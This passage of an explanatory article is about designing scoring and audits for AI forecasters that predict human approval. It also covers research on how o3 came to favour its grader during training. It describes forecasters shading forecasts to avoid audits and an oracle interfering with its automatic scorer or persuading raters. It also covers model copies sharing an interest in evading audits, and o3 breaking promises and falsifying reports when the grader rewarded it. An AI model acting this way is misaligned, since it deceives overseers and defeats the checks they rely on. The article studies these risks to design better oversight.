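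The group's earlier paper, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, shows how to remove this incentive. The company gives every option some chance of being chosen, and divides the score for the chosen option by its probability. For an audit with probability *a* and a forecast with score *s*,

expected payment = *a* × (*s*/*a*) + (1 − *a*) × 0 = *s*

The forecaster can change *a*, the chance of an audit, but gains nothing by doing so. For example, the company might audit half of the weeks with a large gap and multiply their scores by 2, and audit 5% of the other weeks and multiply their scores by 20.

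The paper also proves that this randomness is necessary, because no scoring rule can guarantee that honesty is always the single best policy if some option has no chance of being chosen. As the smallest probability approaches zero, the largest possible score grows without limit. With an audit probability of 0.1%, the company would have to multiply scores by 1,000. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) adds that a machine learning forecaster needs very large amounts of training data when the probabilities are very small.

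Random choice suits audits better than most decisions because an unnecessary audit only wastes some checks, whereas choosing investments at random occasionally means making a terrible one. But *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* does not model forecasters' outside interests. If shading reduces the chance of an audit from 50% to 5%, a forecaster that loses 0.01 from each audit saves 0.0045 on average, so shading by up to 6.7 points is worthwhile. The company would still need to compensate the forecaster or raise the stakes.

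*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts against something the company can observe whatever it decides. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists this among several interchangeable solutions, along with random choice, compensation and competition between forecasters. It is probably the simplest one for an approval log. The company could score forecasts only on the 300 randomly chosen judgments it already collects each week on a protected system. An audit triggered by a large gap would then not affect the score, and the company would not need to weight the scores.

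### Paying forecasters to agree with each other

Protected judgments and audits cost money, so a company might prefer to score forecasters against each other. Such schemes, which economists call peer prediction, typically pay people whose reports match, sometimes with adjustments for how surprising the match is. A forecaster earns the most by reporting honestly if everyone else does too. But people can also match by relying on the same superficial clue, such as the length of an answer.

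Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied this problem in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, with students grading each other's essays in mind. A student can see an essay's length and formatting without reading it. Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme cannot guarantee that honest grading is always the most rewarding way to agree if it uses only the students' reports and its designers don't know in advance how the students' information is distributed.

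They then added spot checks by a trusted grader and compared two schemes. In both, a student whose grade is checked earns more for agreeing with the trusted grader. Students whose grades are not checked receive a fixed amount in the plain scheme and a peer-prediction payment in the other. In the plain scheme, careful work pays if

chance of a check × (expected reward for careful work − expected reward for a shortcut) ≥ cost of the effort

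Suppose forecasters predict either approval or rejection, and earn 1 for matching a checked decision. A careful forecaster matches 80% of the time, and one who looks only at the answer's length matches 50% of the time. If the effort of being careful is equivalent to losing 0.03 per forecast, the company needs to check 10% of forecasts.

Suppose the company pays for unchecked forecasts that match another forecaster's. Two careful forecasters with independent errors match 68% of the time, while two who use length always match. The company would have to check about 56% of forecasts for forecasters to earn more by all working carefully than by all using length.

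Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, every applicable peer-prediction scheme they knew of needs at least as many spot checks as the plain scheme. This result is theoretical. In some experiments on peer prediction, people were honest, but in another they settled on uninformative answers. The plain scheme has also worked in a large class over three years.

Their result is a reason not to train AI forecasters to agree with each other. Different language models often make the same mistakes, so they could agree without communicating, and training would then reinforce those mistakes.

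Gao and colleagues assumed that the chance of a check doesn't depend on what a student reports. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) proved in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* that varying the chance with the report can reduce the number of checks while keeping honesty the best strategy.

In their model, students grade an assignment as good or bad and earn a reward only if a teaching assistant checks their grade and agrees with it. Suppose 60% of assignments are good, students and assistants each judge correctly 90% of the time, and careful grading takes effort worth 5% of the reward. To make careful grading worthwhile, the assistant has to check about 21% of grades if the same rate applies to both "good" and "bad". With separate rates, checking 14% of "good" grades and 19% of "bad" grades is enough. A lazy student would guess "good" because it is the more common grade,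 and checking "good" grades less often reduces the expected reward for that guess.

A company can therefore let audits depend on forecasts without rewarding dishonesty, but it has to set the audit rates and payments together rather than just audit whatever looks suspicious.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can alter the approval it was meant to predict if raters see it before they judge an answer, or if managers change the assistant in response. Researchers call this performative prediction.

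Suppose each answer has a 60% chance of approval, but showing raters a forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way towards it. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is then 65%, which raises approval to 61.25%. This forecast is inaccurate, but it scores slightly better than 60% would, because outcomes become easier to predict as their probability moves away from 50%. If raters moved halfway towards the forecast, the best forecast would be 100%, and approval would rise to 80%.

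Hudson gives a more serious example, in which a hospital provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A prediction of 90% would lead to extra care and so be badly wrong. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, the closest the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

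Keeping the forecasts secret until the ratings are in is already a precaution against tampering, and it also avoids this problem. But it doesn't help managers who need a forecast before there are any ratings, for example to decide whether to release a new assistant.

#### Counterfactual oracles

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to use such forecasts without rewarding manipulation. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions, and a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. It works as follows:

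1. The oracle makes a forecast without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. In a small random share of cases, nobody reads the forecast. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast against it.
3. In all other cases, people read and use the forecast, but the oracle receives no score.

This resembles Christiano's random consultation of a human, but here the purpose is to keep people from seeing the forecast in the scored cases. In the example above, approval in those cases stays at 60%, so the best forecast is 60%, no matter how easily raters are influenced. An oracle that predicts what raters would do if they hadn't seen its forecast is well suited to detecting tampering.

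One objection is that this moves the problem to the automatic scoring system. An oracle that could interfere with that system could give itself a perfect score, and people would struggle to notice because they are not allowed to see the forecast. For an approval log, the company could make interference harder by collecting the ratings first, then computing the score with a simple formula on a separate machine.

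The design also assumes the oracle cares only about the score for the current question. An oracle that cared about later scores could use the forecasts people do read to make future outcomes easier to predict, for example by persuading raters to approve of nearly everything. No scoring formula can rule this out, because it depends on what the oracle has learned to pursue.

#### Competing forecasters

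Hudson's solution lets people read every forecast and always act on it. Two or more forecasters predict what would happen under each possible decision. The score for each is

own accuracy − average accuracy of the others

where accuracy is measured by a proper scoring rule for the chosen option. The scores always add up to zero, so making the outcome easier to predict benefits the other forecasters just as much.

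For example, suppose a manager will choose whichever of two options is more likely to succeed, and the real chances are 50% and 25%. The logarithmic scoring rule gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. A single honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69. By claiming that the first option has only a 20% chance, it can make the manager choose the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and expect −0.56.

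Now suppose a second forecaster honestly predicts 50%, and the manager uses the more favourable prediction for each option. The manager chooses the first option despite the lie, and the dishonest forecaster's expected score is 0.22 lower than its rival's. If both had been honest, each would have scored zero.

Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring, the manager chooses the best option in every equilibrium, meaning any set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can provide the required incentive for honesty. The main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't.

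Hudson also tested joint scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained without it became better at predicting the outcomes of the actions they steered the decision-maker towards, but worse at predicting outcomes overall. With joint scoring, overall accuracy improved and the decision-maker got better results. It also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson acknowledges that this was a toy environment, and nobody in it judged real AI outputs.

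Joint scoring doesn't remove an interest that the forecasters share, such as avoiding an audit. Suppose each loses 0.01 if there is an audit, and both shade their forecasts by slightly less than 10 points, so their scores cancel out. A forecaster that switched to honest forecasts would gain slightly less than 0.01 in score, but would lose 0.01 if its honesty triggered an audit. Two copies of the same AI model might well share such an interest.

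A prize for the most accurate forecaster can't replace a reward based on the difference in forecasters' scores, because rewarding only rank encourages exaggeration. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an answer has a 60% chance of approval, and one reports 60%. If the other also reports 60%, they tie. If it reports 61% instead, it wins whenever the rater approves, so it expects to win 60% of the time.

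### Who chooses and pays the forecaster

An outside interest often comes from the forecaster's employer. If the team that built an AI assistant also chooses the forecaster, it can replace one whose forecasts keep leading to audits.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar conflict of interest in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher.

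The researchers changed who assigned and paid the auditors for some plants, and had people check the auditors' readings. The auditors became more truthful and wrongly declared far fewer plants compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution. According to Harvard Business School's summary of the study, audits were 80% more likely to be falsely favourable when the factory chose and paid the auditor. Because the experiment changed payment, assignment and checking together, this figure doesn't show how much each mattered.

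The auditors falsified their readings just enough to avoid trouble, as the shading calculation predicts. A company could look for weekly gaps that cluster just below its alarm threshold. Not finding any would be weak reassurance, since a forecaster who can't see the log can't reliably place the gap just below the threshold. It would be better to have an independent organisation choose the forecasters and pay them the same however many alarms they cause.

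### AI forecasters that respond to the scorer

Training can give an AI forecaster interests of its own. If the forecaster and the assistant it checks are copies of one model, or if developers trained them towards the same goals, the forecaster might bias its forecasts to protect the assistant. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens. Goel and colleagues' finding that models rate similar models higher is consistent with it, but shared mistakes could explain that finding without any such motive.

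There is better evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes its scorer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collaborated on the work.

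The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, because a model told directly what the automatic grader rewarded might recognise the statement as a test. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

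| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which a model could falsify a report, showed a similar change. The researchers also measured choices unrelated to honesty, such as using single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 tests, models increasingly sided with the grader during training, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear in some tests but mixed in others.

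To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). The method usually identified the right party, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers blame weak training of that model. Their explanation is plausible, but the method still has not fully passed the check. They also can't rule out that some other feature of the documents favoured one party.

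These experiments measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) covers how often a model reasons about the grader. During the same phase of o3's training, the model increasingly reasoned in writing about how a task was scored or monitored. The share of responses to alignment tests in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In at least one test, reasoning about scoring increased while total reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole trend.

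In another test, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its release. Its awareness of being evaluated increased during training, but not in the version where scoring below the threshold would prevent release. An approval forecaster whose forecast can trigger an audit faces a similar threshold.

Reading a forecaster's reasoning may not be enough to show whether it is shading its forecasts. In the test about falsifying reports, the share of responses with reasoning about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9% late in this phase to 2.7% in the released model, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had just stopped writing about oversight.

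Sensitivity to the scorer can be useful in a forecaster. The theory of scoring rules assumes that forecasters try to maximise their scores, so a model that does so should respond well to scores based on protected judgments. But if it came to believe that the company really scored it against the log, it might predict the log regardless of its instructions.

A company could test for this by adapting the experiment. It would train one copy of its forecaster on documents that say the scorer uses the log and managers want the raters' real decisions, and another copy on documents that say the reverse. Both copies would then forecast approval of the same answers, given the same evidence that tampering had raised recorded approval from 60% to 70%. If the first copy forecast about 70% and the second about 60%, the forecaster would be predicting what the scorer uses instead of what managers want. Forecasts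 of about 60% from both copies would be encouraging, provided the company had checked that the training changed what each copy believed about the scorer.
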